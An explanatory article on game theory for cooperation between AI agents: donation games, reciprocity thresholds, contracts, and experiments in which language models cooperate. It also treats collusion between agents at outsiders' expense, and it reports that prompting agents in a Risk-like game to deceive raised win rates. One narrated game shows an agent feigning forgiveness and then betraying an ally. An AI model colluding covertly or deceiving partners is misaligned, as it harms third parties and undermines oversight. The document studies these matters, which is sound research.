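# When AI agents should help one another, and when their cooperation is collusion

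## Help between agents: costs, benefits and outsiders

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as writing software, answering customers, setting prices or directing other programs. Agents often work alongside agents that serve other people, and one may use its own time, access or money to get another out of difficulty. Some of this help is plainly useful, but some resembles price-fixing between companies. The main questions are when help is worth giving and when it is collusion. Economists and game theorists developed most of the vocabulary for answering them long before AI agents existed, to describe people and firms.

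### The basic terms

An *agent*, in the general sense, is anyone or anything that makes choices and acts on them. A *principal* is the party on whose behalf an agent acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) allows a principal to be an individual, a group or some other entity. For example, the seller of a house is the principal of the estate agent who markets it. Suppose that this estate agent gives up an afternoon to show a flat for an estate agent at another firm who is ill. The first estate agent is the *helper*, the second is the *recipient*, and anyone else the favour affects, such as a buyer who waits all afternoon for a call, is an *outsider*. The seller has some claim on that afternoon, and an AI agent's principal has a similar claim because the computing time and money that the agent spends on a favour usually belong to the principal.

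The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines its subject as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes, possibly ones that no player intended. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies a player's own preferences. If a commuter would pay up to £3 to sit rather than stand, her payoff from sitting is 3 higher than her payoff from standing. Whether she gets a seat depends on when everybody else sets out.

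A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Drivers are in an equilibrium that works well when they all keep to the right, or all keep to the left. Other equilibria are bad for everyone in them. When a whole concert audience stands, people see no better than if they all sat, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) uses the term *social dilemma* for a game with at least one equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome.

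In a *repeated game*, the same players face the same choice many times, like neighbours who take in each other's parcels. Expecting another round can give them a reason to help. A *coalition* is a subset of the players who coordinate their choices, such as three tenants who go to the landlord together while a fourth does not.

### The donation game

The simplest model of help is the *donation game*. Iyer and Killingback illustrate it with two men, John and Bill, who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Each man decides whether to give blood, which costs the donor an amount c and brings the recipient a larger benefit b. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, set out the same rules without the example and specify that both players decide at the same time.

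Let the cost be 2 and the benefit 5, and call the players A and B. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | b − c, b − c = 3, 3 | −c, b = −2, 5 |
| **A does not help** | b, −c = 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B helps, A gets 3 by helping too and 5 by not helping. If B doesn't help, A gets −2 by helping and 0 by not helping. Either way, A is better off by 2, the cost of helping, if it doesn't help. B can reason in the same way, so neither helps and both get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had helped. Iyer and Killingback note that neither agent helping is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

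That argument holds however large the benefit is. If the benefit were 500 instead of 5, A would still be better off by 2 if it refused, because whether A receives the 500 depends only on B's choice. A player that plays once and cares only about its own payoff therefore has no reason to help, even when the recipient would gain far more than the helper would lose. Helping makes sense for such a player only if something is added to the model, such as a future in which the recipient can repay it or an aim that the two agents share.

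The donation game is a type of *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better to "defect" whatever the other does, yet both do better if both "cooperate" than if both defect. In the version in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Not every prisoner's dilemma can be converted this way, because refusing to help in a donation game saves a player the same amount whatever the other does, while in some prisoner's dilemmas the saving depends on the other player's choice.

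A and B could escape the trap by choosing as a coalition, because they would then compare 3 each with 0 each and both help. *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks* describes such a joint switch as profitable for every member of the coalition because they all make it. The article distinguishes the joint decision, which benefits everyone who takes part, from the resulting acts of help, each of which on its own leaves the helper worse off. This does not settle how the members hold one another to the agreement. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that cooperative game theory, which studies coalitions, assumes some mechanism for enforcing agreements, but most of their own paper concerns players who lack one.

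Not all help poses this dilemma. Iyer and Killingback contrast the donation game, in which the helper gets nothing from its own act, with the *snowdrift game*, in which two men are stuck in a car behind a bank of snow. Clearing the road costs 2 in total, and getting home is worth 5 to each of them. A man who shovels alone ends up with 3, while both get 0 if neither shovels, so a purely selfish man will dig if he expects the other not to. They may still quarrel over who digs. Two agents that need the same broken tool repaired are in roughly this position.

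### When a third party is affected

The next example adds an outsider, C, to A and B. A helps B once, again at a cost of 2 and with a benefit of 5, and C takes no part in the decision. This example recurs below.

| C's loss | A | B | C | A and B together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +5 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Small | −2 | +5 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Large | −2 | +5 | −10 | +3 | −7 |

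Suppose that A, B and C are software agents that work for different teams in one company and share a queue for computing time. A gives up some of its own allotment and uses its access to move B's job to the front. C loses nothing if it has no job in the queue, 1 if it has a job that can stand a short delay, and 10 if the delay makes it miss a deadline. A and B behave identically in all three cases, and their combined net gain is always 3. An auditor with complete records of A's losses and B's gains, but nothing else, could not tell whether the favour was harmless or made C lose more than A and B together gained.

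C's loss is an *externality*, a gain or loss to someone outside the transaction. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the standard example of a factory that pollutes. Its owner weighs the direct costs of production against the profit but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the tourists who stay away. Because production costs the owner less than it costs society, the factory produces too much. Research has the opposite problem. Others profit from the knowledge a firm produces without paying for it, so firms do less research than would be best for everyone. Similarly, an agent that helps a peer by repairing software also benefits the twenty other agents that rely on it, so counting only the pair's costs and benefits understates what the help was worth.

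Helbling describes two classic remedies that apply to A, B and C. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. If A and B had to pay for C's loss, they would still be 2 ahead when that loss was 1, so they would go on helping. When it was 10 they would be 7 behind, so they would stop. In 1960 Ronald Coase pointed out that the parties might settle the matter themselves. If C stood to lose 10, C would pay up to 10 to prevent the favour, and A and B would give it up for anything above 3, so a payment of 6, for example, would leave everyone better off than the favour would. If C stood to lose only 1, C could not offer enough, and the help would go ahead.

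Coase's solution needs clear property rights, easy bargaining and both sides to know the relevant facts. Favours between agents may well fail the last condition, because C can hardly bargain over a change to the queue that it never hears about. Pigou's tax needs somebody to measure the harm. Under Coase's solution, C also ends up paying to be left alone. Whether that is fair depends on whether C had a right to its place in the queue, and therefore on the *baseline*, the outcome against which C's loss is measured. If C got its place by jumping ahead of B an hour earlier, "C loses 10" seems a strange description of what A did.

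The totals in the last column make sense only if the three parties' gains and losses are measured in the same unit, such as money or hours of work. Where the total is +2, C is still worse off, and nobody asked C. People will disagree about whether the larger gain to A and B justifies that.

Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, created much the same contrast in the laboratory. They had 120 students at the University of Stavanger play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. Mutual cooperation paid each player 40 units and mutual defection 25; a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator 12. In one treatment, the game affected only the two players. In the other, their payoffs were the same, but each defection also sent 25 units to a student organisation that serves the whole university. Cooperation between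 the players therefore came at the public's expense. Mutual cooperation was best for the pair, giving them 80 units in total against 50 for mutual defection. With the organisation's money included, the total was lowest when both cooperated (80 units), higher when one did (87) and highest when neither did (100).

The students could see all of this on their screens, and at first it seems to have restrained them. In the opening round, 35% cooperated when the public stood to lose, against 55% when it did not. With experience the gap reversed, and over all matches and rounds the rate was 48% with the harm and 37% without it. Johnsen and Kvaløy suggest that a player who expects a partner to hold back for the public's sake, and then finds the partner cooperating, comes to care more about that partner. The evidence is thin, because the overall difference is significant only at the ten percent level,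 the sums were small, and Johnsen and Kvaløy also mention a bribery experiment in which greater harm to the public made people less willing to offer bribes. It still counts against the assumption that two parties who know about an outsider's loss will stop of their own accord.

### Worth giving, and wrongly given

A is 2 worse off in every row of the A, B and C table, so why should it help? The answer depends on A's goal. If A cares about its own payoff, it needs some benefit in return. If A and B share an aim, B's gain of 5 may already count as a gain for A, and A needs nothing in return. Either answer may ignore the effect on C.

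Whether help between agents is collusion depends partly on how it affects outsiders. Conitzer and Oesterheld, whose paper is about getting AI agents to cooperate, acknowledge that people sometimes want the opposite. Firms are supposed to compete on price, and cooperation between their pricing programs can hurt everyone who buys from them. Some methods for making AI safe also depend on AI systems competing with one another. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that much of the analysis is useful for both promoting and preventing cooperation, because preventing it requires knowing when it arises. For example, expecting to deal with each other for longer may make two colleagues more helpful, but it may also help two rival sellers keep prices high.

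Collusion has no universal definition, according to Hammond and colleagues. They write that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and that the classic examples also break some law, rule or ethical standard. Many writers distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from *tacit collusion*, where they achieve the effect of a cartel without communicating. For AI systems, Hammond and colleagues define collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation.

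The proposed definitions of collusion depend on different facts about A and B. On one view, the two collude if their actions harm C. On another, they collude if the help departs from the objective a principal gave its agent, even if C loses nothing. The traditional test in competition law is whether there was an agreement. Other definitions depend on whether the agents acted in secret, or whether the people responsible for them disapprove. Suppose that A openly moves B's job up the queue, with both principals' approval, and C misses its deadline as a result. This is collusion under a definition based on the outsider's loss, but not under one that requires secrecy.

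## Help as an investment that must be repaid

One reason for A to give up 2 so that B can gain 5 is that A expects to get more than 2 back. This treats help as an investment. A self-interested agent weighs what it gives up against how much it may get back and how likely that is, and it refuses if the expected return is too small.

This view is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on goodwill. *Reciprocity* (Sen, 1996) considers open systems, which agents with different owners can join and leave, so designers can't count on other agents to share their agent's goals. If every agent helped whenever another asked, they would all do well, but a newcomer that accepted help and never gave any could exploit them. An agent that helps only when it expects a return limits what such a newcomer can take. It also gives the others a reason to help, because they lose its future help if they refuse.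 It can also justify its favours to its own principal, who pays for the time they take and may ask what was gained in return.

### When the same agents meet again

Suppose A and B play the donation game repeatedly, and after each round they meet again with probability w, the *continuation probability*. Each helps until the other refuses once, then never helps again.

If A always helps, it gains b − c in every round. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on. A's expected total is

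(b − c)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w).

If A refuses in the first round while B helps, A gains b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, which simplifies to

w ≥ c/b.

With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 5, w must be at least 0.4. At exactly 0.4, A expects 3/0.6 = 5 from helping and 5 from refusing, so it has no preference. At 0.2, it expects only 3.75 from helping and should refuse. At 0.75, the chance of another round that Johnsen and Kvaløy gave their students, it expects 12 from helping. The threshold is low, because two agents meet fewer than twice on average when w is 0.4.

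The condition can also be written wb ≥ c, which resembles an investor's calculation. A gives up c now for a probability w of receiving b next time. The size of the benefit matters here, though it didn't in the single game. If b were 500, a continuation probability of 0.004 would be enough.

A gentler strategy than threatening to stop for good is *tit-for-tat*, which means helping in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. In the donation game, tit-for-tat leads to the same threshold. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* credits the general idea to Robert Trivers (1971) and Robert Axelrod (1984), who called the chance of further meetings the "shadow of the future". A high chance of further meetings makes cooperation possible, between rival sellers as well as colleagues, but doesn't guarantee it. If B refuses whatever A does, A should refuse too, however high w is.

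### When partners change but records follow them

A may never meet B again and still have a reason to help, if A's next partner hears about it. Suppose that every agent meets a new partner each time and helps unless it knows that the partner refuses to help others. Let q be the probability that a partner knows A's record. If A always helps, it gains b − c at each meeting. If A always refuses, it gains b from the partners who don't know its record and nothing from those who do, or (1 − q)b on average. Helping is at least as good when b − c ≥ (1 − q)b, and so when

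q ≥ c/b.

The threshold has the same form as before, but the chance of being recognised replaces the chance of meeting again. If helping takes 2 units from A and gives its partner 5, four in ten partners must know A's record to meet the threshold.

That calculation assumes that records accurately reflect what an agent did. If they don't, an agent can lose by helping. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (2026) describes such a case with two agents. One helps any partner with probability h, out of gratitude. The other helps only partners with a good image, and the grateful agent has one with probability g. The grateful agent therefore gains gb − hc on average. At the usual cost and benefit, it gains 2.4 per meeting if it helps 80% of the time and has a good image 80% of the time. If its image is good only 30% of the time, it loses 0.1 per meeting, although it helps just as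 often.

### Two decision rules for software agents

These thresholds assume that A already knows who its partner is and what each act of help is worth, but a working agent has to find that out. In *DEPINT*, Sichman (1998) designed agents that look for suitable partners by working out whom they need and who needs them. Each agent does this using a description it keeps of the others' goals, abilities, resources and plans. The design does not presume that agents will help each other.

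Sichman gives the example of a research laboratory where a telecommunications expert has to review a paper on signal processing and a signal-processing expert has to review one on telecommunications. Each can do only the other's review, a situation Sichman calls *reciprocal dependence*, so he predicts that they will swap. A third researcher, who works on multi-agent systems, needs someone to typeset a paper in LaTeX. Both experts know LaTeX, but neither needs anything from him, so they have no reason to help. He would do better to ask a younger colleague who also knows LaTeX and wants to write the same paper but has no plan for it.

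Sichman calls it *mutual dependence* when two agents need each other for the same goal, and he ranks it above a swap. In a swap, the expert who gets a review first could fail to return the favour, but co-authors get the finished paper together. He also prefers partners who already know that they depend on each other, because then nobody has to persuade anyone. His scheme doesn't account for how much help is worth. It can identify two people who should trade reviews, but it doesn't cover what one of them should do if the other's paper is five times as long.

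Sen's rule takes into account the size of each favour. He objected that tit-for-tat has no way to compare favours. If A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs and then asks for a two-hour lift to the airport, under tit-for-tat B should agree, because A helped last time. Sen also pointed out that if agents help only those who have already helped them, nobody will ever help first.

His solution is to make the decision partly random. The probability that an agent agrees to help is

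P = 1 / (1 + exp[(extra cost − β × average cost − balance) / τ]).

The *balance* is what the agent has saved through this partner's help, minus what it has spent helping this partner. The constant β sets how large a favour the agent will consider for a stranger, relative to the average cost of its own tasks, and τ sets how sharply the probability falls as the cost rises. Sen used β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75.

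He tried the rule on agents that deliver packages from a central depot along four straight roads, to addresses one, two or three units away. An agent that delivers a package alone pays twice the distance, so the average cost is 4 if all distances are equally common. Suppose that agents X and Y each have a package for an address two units down the same road. Y would pay 4 to go alone. X is going anyway and would pay 2 extra to carry both packages. If they have never dealt with each other, the balance is 0 and

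P = 1 / (1 + exp[(2 − 0.5 × 4 − 0) / 0.75]) = 1 / (1 + exp 0) = 0.5.

If X agrees, its balance with Y falls to −2, and the probability that it would repeat the favour drops to about 6.5%. Y has saved 4, so if X asks for a similar favour, Y agrees with a probability of 99.5%. Once Y has returned the favour, X's balance is +2, and the probability that it would help again rises to about 93.5%. If Y never returns the favour and X happens to help a second time, the probability of a third favour is about 0.5%. X therefore seldom loses much to a selfish partner.

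Sen reported that groups of agents using the rule completed their deliveries nearly as efficiently as possible and shared the work fairly. In *The evolution and stability of cooperative traits*, Sen and Dutta (2002) also described such behaviour as able to resist exploitation by selfish agents. This protection requires agents to recognise one another, which Sen assumed they could do. Otherwise, an agent could return under a new name and start again with a balance of 0 and a probability of 0.5. In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) also assumed that agents stay for a long time or that the group changes slowly, which has much the same effect as a high w.

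### When agents meet only once

Two agents that will never meet again, and whose records nobody sees, need some other reason to help. A *contract* can provide one by changing the payoffs. Suppose A and B agree in advance that if only one of them helps, the other will pay it 3. If B helps, A gets 3 by helping and 5 − 3 = 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −2 + 3 = 1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Each agent therefore does better by helping, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2, the cost of helping, has the same effect. If only B needs help, B can buy it for a price between 2 and 5.

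A *mediator* is a third party that acts for the agents that choose to use it. Suppose both agents know that the mediator will help on A's and B's behalf if both have signed up, and refuse on behalf of an agent that signs up alone. If B has signed up, A gets 3 by signing up too and 0 by refusing to help. If B hasn't, A does equally well by signing up or refusing, so signing up is never worse for A than refusing.

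In a *conditional commitment*, an agent binds itself to help another if the other has bound itself in the same way. Software agents may be able to do this without a third party. If they can read each other's code, each can check whether the other's code will make it help in return, and help only if it will.

All of these depend on something outside the game. Contracts need enforcement, mediators need the agents' trust, and the code an agent inspects has to be the code that runs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that one agent can't always transfer value to another. An owner attached to an object loses more by giving it away than the new owner gains.

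Tewolde and colleagues, who work mainly at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Toronto, compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts as ways of supporting cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for part of the work. They proved that all four can support full cooperation among selfish players. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, this holds when play is likely enough to continue after each round. They then tested how language models use the four methods.

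The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and the older GPT-4o. Each model was told to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas. One was a donation game, in which a player could give up 1 point so that another player gained 2. With repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8, and the agents saw the last three rounds. With mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the terms and voted on them. The agents made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The table scales payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

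| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After the most successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs gained a larger share at each step. With no mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often, and the other models displaced it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation. This is good evidence that selfish agents can find help worthwhile, and the models usually justified their choices by their own payoffs. However, the near-perfect scores come from populations that had lost most of their poor partners.

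The reputation results are harder to explain as investment. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents can easily see what a contract changes, but have to interpret a history of other agents' choices. He also warns that the comparison covers particular versions of each mechanism. A reputation system with an agreed standard for judging past behaviour might have done better.

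Tewolde also describes later experiments in which models were given a score for how similar their decisions were to a partner's. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or from random numbers. An agent that helps because of a score, without considering how it was produced, is taking a risk it hasn't properly assessed.

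### Short alliances between rivals

In the donation game, B's gain does not harm A. Between rivals, it can, because B may later use the help against A. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a war game based on *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player may open one private negotiation, attack neighbours, and place up to two troops on a rival's territory as *support*. Players can break any deals they make.

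A player can't use support troops on its own territory and loses any it hasn't given away by the end of the turn. It therefore loses nothing directly by giving them away, but doing so makes a competitor stronger.

In one part of O'Neill and colleagues' study, 40 students and academics at one university played 82 games, each against three AI agents. The humans won 41.5% of their games. When AI agents then played from the same starting positions, a mixed group built on six models won 22.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, won 44.6%.

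The human players drove harder bargains than the AI agents. They reached a deal in a smaller share of their negotiations, and they promised support in only about one deal in sixteen, compared with more than one in three for the mixed agents. Yet they received promises of support slightly more often than the agents did. Gemini 3.1 Pro promised support in about half its deals and still won as often as people did, so winning did not require withholding promises. The human players kept 65.4% of their agreements, significantly fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.7% but not clearly different from the mixed agents' 70.2%.

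To test particular strategies, O'Neill and colleagues added instructions to the mixed agents' prompts and ran each version from 162 starting positions.

| Added instruction | Promises of support per deal, given | Promises of support per deal, received | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.29 | 22.2% |
| Keep to one partner | 0.54 | 0.31 | 16.7% |
| Seek support | 0.53 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
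| Ask for better terms | 0.50 | 0.44 | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 0.40 | 0.31 | 32.7% |

Agents that sought support promised help about as often as agents that kept to one partner, but they got far more promises in return and won almost twice as often. This fits the investment view, since supporting a rival helped an agent when the rival gave something back. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions also changed other behaviour, and the drop from 22.2% to 16.7% could be chance. Agents that could not negotiate won only 12.3% of their games, which is a clearer sign that alliances were worth having.

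The agents with a single partner kept more of their agreements than the unmodified agents, 77.0% against 70.6%, and deceived their partners less. Repeated dealings seem to have made them more reliable, as the theory of repeated games would suggest, but this didn't help them win. Their instructions told them to return to the same partner whatever happened, so their partners could not lose them as allies and had little reason to repay their help.

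Players could also win without a favourable exchange of support, and deception had the highest success rate. But the AI agents it worked against agreed to a deal in about 94% of negotiations, and more suspicious opponents might have punished it. O'Neill and colleagues describe one game in which a player, Yellow, hid its objective from Blue, allied with both Blue and Green, and talked Blue into attacking Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its support, and then turned on it to win on turn 17. Blue's help was a bad investment because once Yellow could win, it needed nothing more from Blue.

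### Known endings, mistakes and weak partners

Yellow's last move shows a general weakness. If A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has a reason to help in the tenth. Since both will refuse in the tenth round regardless, helping in the ninth brings no help in return. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues therefore kept their players from knowing which round would be the last. Real agents often do know, for instance when a task ends at a fixed hour.

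An agent can have reason to help even when it knows the interaction will end. The company that runs it carries on after the agent finishes its work, so the company's reputation is still at stake if others can tell whose agent it was. A contract can also require help in the last round. The backward reasoning, moreover, works only if each agent is certain that the other will follow it all the way. If B might be playing tit-for-tat, A has reason to keep helping until near the end. None of these reasons applies to an anonymous agent that knows it is making its last move.

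Under the threat to stop helping for good, A and B never help each other again if A once mistakes help for a refusal. Tit-for-tat is only a little better. *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation* (Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker, 2018) shows that if one tit-for-tat player starts by helping and the other by refusing, they take turns helping for ever. A single misreading can put them in the same position. If helping takes 2 from the helper and gives 5 to the other player, each would then get 5 and −2 alternately, an average of 1.5 instead of the 3 they would get by always helping each other.

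A softer response can stop the alternation. In one model that Polevoy and colleagues analyse, an agent's action is a weighted average of its own natural kindness and the other agent's last action towards it. If two agents have kindness 0 and 0.5 and weight the two terms equally, their actions settle at 1/6 and 1/3, so neither becomes fully helpful. Polevoy and colleagues assume that agents follow this formula instead of choosing the action that benefits them most, so the result doesn't show that softer reciprocity is in an agent's interest.

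Under Sen's rule, an overlooked favour matters less as a relationship develops. If X overlooks the first favour it receives from Y, X's balance is −2 instead of +2, and its probability of helping is 6.5% instead of 93.5%. If X has overlooked one favour after four complete exchanges, its balance is +4 instead of +8, but its probability of helping is still 99.5%.

The investment view is weakest when the partner has little to offer. If B can return only b′ when A helps, the condition for A becomes w ≥ c/b′. When A's cost is 2 and B can return 3, w must be at least 2/3. When B can return 2 or less, no continuation probability below 1 is high enough. The researcher in Sichman's laboratory who needed typesetting from the two experts had little to offer them in return. Hendrycks (2023) raises a similar worry about people and AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He expects AI agents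 to surpass humans eventually and argues that the mechanisms that foster altruism among people might then fail.

On the investment view, A may still have reason to help a weak partner, because somebody else may see the favour and reward it, or the partner's principal may pay for it. Help still depends on a return, so if nobody will ever repay A, a purely self-interested A should refuse. But agents, including language models, sometimes help with no prospect of return.

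An agent may help another because its own goal includes the other's success. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had six copies of the same model play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one version, each copy tried to get the highest personal score. In another, the copies formed two teams of three, and each tried to get the highest score for itself and its team. Two of the three models tested cooperated more in the team version, even in the first round, before players knew who their partner was. Two of each player's five possible partners were team-mates, so helping an unknown partner had a fair chance of helping the player's own team. Tonini and Galke attribute the increase to repeated play combined with rivalry between groups, but the team version also changed the agents' goal, so the extra cooperation need not have been an investment.

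## Help as a contribution to a shared objective

An agent that shares a goal with its partner has a reason to help even if it gets nothing in return. Suppose A and B are writing the same software, and A can save B 5 hours of work by spending 2. The project saves 3 hours overall, and it doesn't matter whose hours they were. On this view, help should be judged by how much it advances the shared goal.

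This view avoids the main weaknesses of treating help as an investment. The help still saves 3 hours in the last round of a game, or when it goes to a stranger whose record nobody keeps. The agents don't need to track who owes whom, and a weak partner is worth helping if its part of the work matters. The view also rules out some favours that an investor would do. If B would reward A well for dropping an urgent repair to tidy B's files, a self-interested A might agree, but an A that cares about the project should carry on with the repair.

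### Benevolent agents

In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1984) observed that virtually all researchers in distributed AI, the study of programs that solve problems jointly, had given their agents identical or at least non-conflicting goals. Such agents passed one another data and carried out whatever tasks the others requested. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the *benevolent agent assumption* and rejected it because real-world agents have their own desires. For example, an automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another secretary has to represent its owner's wishes.

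In their alternative, each agent lists the joint actions it would accept. Any joint action that appears on every list is a possible deal. If there are several, an arbiter picks one, and the agents must then carry it out. Rosenschein and Genesereth thought such bargaining would be useful even among agents that share a goal. Robots building a space station all want to finish it, but they may still get in each other's way when fuel runs low or parts drift off. Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1991) describe a more basic conflict, in which agents want the same job done but each prefers to do as little of it as possible.

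Unconditional benevolence is also flawed when nobody's goals conflict, because an agent that grants every request never considers whether helping does more good than harm. If a robot abandons a half-finished weld to fetch a colleague a slightly better spanner, the station may take longer to build, even though both robots wanted only to build it.

### Help as part of a joint plan

Theories of joint planning offered a more careful account of help between agents with a common goal. One of the best known is *SharedPlans*, which Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner introduced in 1990. *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities* (Grosz and Kraus, 1993) extended it to larger groups and to tasks that some members contract out to others. A shared plan consists of the agents' beliefs about what they have to do and their intentions to do it. The plan can be incomplete, and each agent may know the details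 of only its own part.

The theory distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Suppose Alice and Bob are cooking for a dinner party. Alice intends to make the main course. She cannot intend to make Bob's appetizer, since that is his job, but she can intend that the appetizer succeed, which gives her a reason to help him. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) points out that, under this theory, agents can plan together without having to intend to perform one another's acts.

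Alice may intend that Bob succeed without knowing how much trouble to take to help him. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) proposed a calculation for deciding when to help in *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning*. An agent predicts how the joint activity will go with and without its help, and it helps if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of helping, including any loss to its own part of the plan in the meantime.

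In their example, Alice discovers that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Bob is making mushroom puffs and a 0.3 chance that he is making a salad. If she leaves the kitchen to find him, her own dish may spoil. Suppose that an appetizer everyone can eat adds 10 to the value of the dinner, mushroom puffs add nothing, and Bob would switch to a salad if he knew about the allergy.

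If Alice says nothing, the appetizer is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. If she tells Bob, it is worth 10, so telling him brings an expected gain of 7. If the risk to her own dish amounts to an expected loss of 4, she should go, and the dinner will be better by 3 on average. If the chance of mushroom puffs were only 0.3, the expected gain would be 3, and she should stay with her sauce.

The same reasoning applies to any act of help that is useless if the partner doesn't need it. With a probability p that B needs the help, A should give it when

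p × b > c.

Alice should go if p is above 4/10. The threshold is also 0.4 in the standing example, where the cost is 2 and the benefit is 5. The ratio c/b set the threshold in the repeated game too, but the uncertainty there was about whether B would be there to return the favour, whereas here A is uncertain only about whether the favour will help B.

Bob could also ask. Under Kamar and colleagues' rule for questions, he considers each possible answer, works out how much changing his plan would help, and weights that improvement by the answer's probability. If he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a guest can't eat mushrooms, and changing the plan would then be worth 10, asking is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so he shouldn't ask if doing so has a downside of 4. Alice has to bring it up because she knows about the guest's diet.

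Kamar and colleagues tested their rules in Colored Trails, a board game in which players use a chip of the right colour to enter each square. Only one player could see which squares were traps. That player could give the other chips or warn it about traps, at a cost, and each player's score depended partly on the other's. Across 500 games, helping according to the rules produced higher joint scores than giving away random chips. When the helper had good information about its partner's chips, following the rules also produced higher joint scores than never giving chips away. When the helper was very uncertain about them, the advantage over not helping was statistically significant at only one of the costs tested.

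Warnings worked best when the helper understood its partner's situation well. When traps changed often, questions from the partner worked at least as well as warnings, because the partner expected changes and knew it was worth asking. These results support calculating whether help is worthwhile over helping automatically, but the conditions were unusually favourable because all the agents knew and accepted the same measure of group success, and none of them lied.

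### Hamilton's rule and the weight on a partner's success

Alice and Bob value the dinner as a whole. Other agents may have separate goals but still care to some extent about each other's success. A rule from biology expresses how much. *Hamilton's rule*, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states that natural selection favours a costly act of help when

r × b > c.

Here b and c are measured in offspring, and r is the *relatedness* of the two animals, roughly the probability that they share the same genes. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate the rule with a lioness that feeds her sister's starving cub. The sister keeps one cub that would otherwise have died. The helper's own healthy cub gets less food, a loss they put at a quarter of a cub. With r at 0.5, the benefit counts as half a cub, which is more than the loss,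 so the act passes the test.

In the standing example, A should help B if r × 5 > 2, so r must be above 0.4. If r is 0.5, A values B's gain at 2.5 and helps, since it loses only 2 by doing so, but if r is 0.25, it values the gain at 1.25 and refuses. If the chance that B needs the help is only 0.7, the expected benefit falls to 3.5 and r must be above 0.57.

A large enough weight on the other agent's reward also removes the dilemma from a single donation game. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives simulated agents short genetic codes and adds to each agent's reward the rewards of others, multiplied by their genetic similarity, r. Two agents that share three genes out of four have an r of 0.75. If B helps, A's total is 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 for helping and 5 − 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 for refusing. If B refuses, A's total is −2 + 0.75 × 5 = 1.75 for helping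 and 0 for refusing. Helping is better for A by 1.75 in both cases, without a second round, a contract or reputation.

Butler and Egerstedt, who work on robotics at the University of California, Irvine, replaced genes with tasks. They measure an agent's success by its progress towards its goal and define r as

r = importance of B's task ÷ importance of A's task.

Multiplying both sides of Hamilton's rule by the importance of A's task shows that A helps when B's gain, weighted by the importance of B's task, is greater than A's loss, weighted by the importance of A's. Such help increases a shared objective, the weighted total of everyone's progress. Unlike genetic relatedness, this r can be above 1. If B's task is three times as important as A's, A should give up anything less than 15 units of progress so that B can gain 5.

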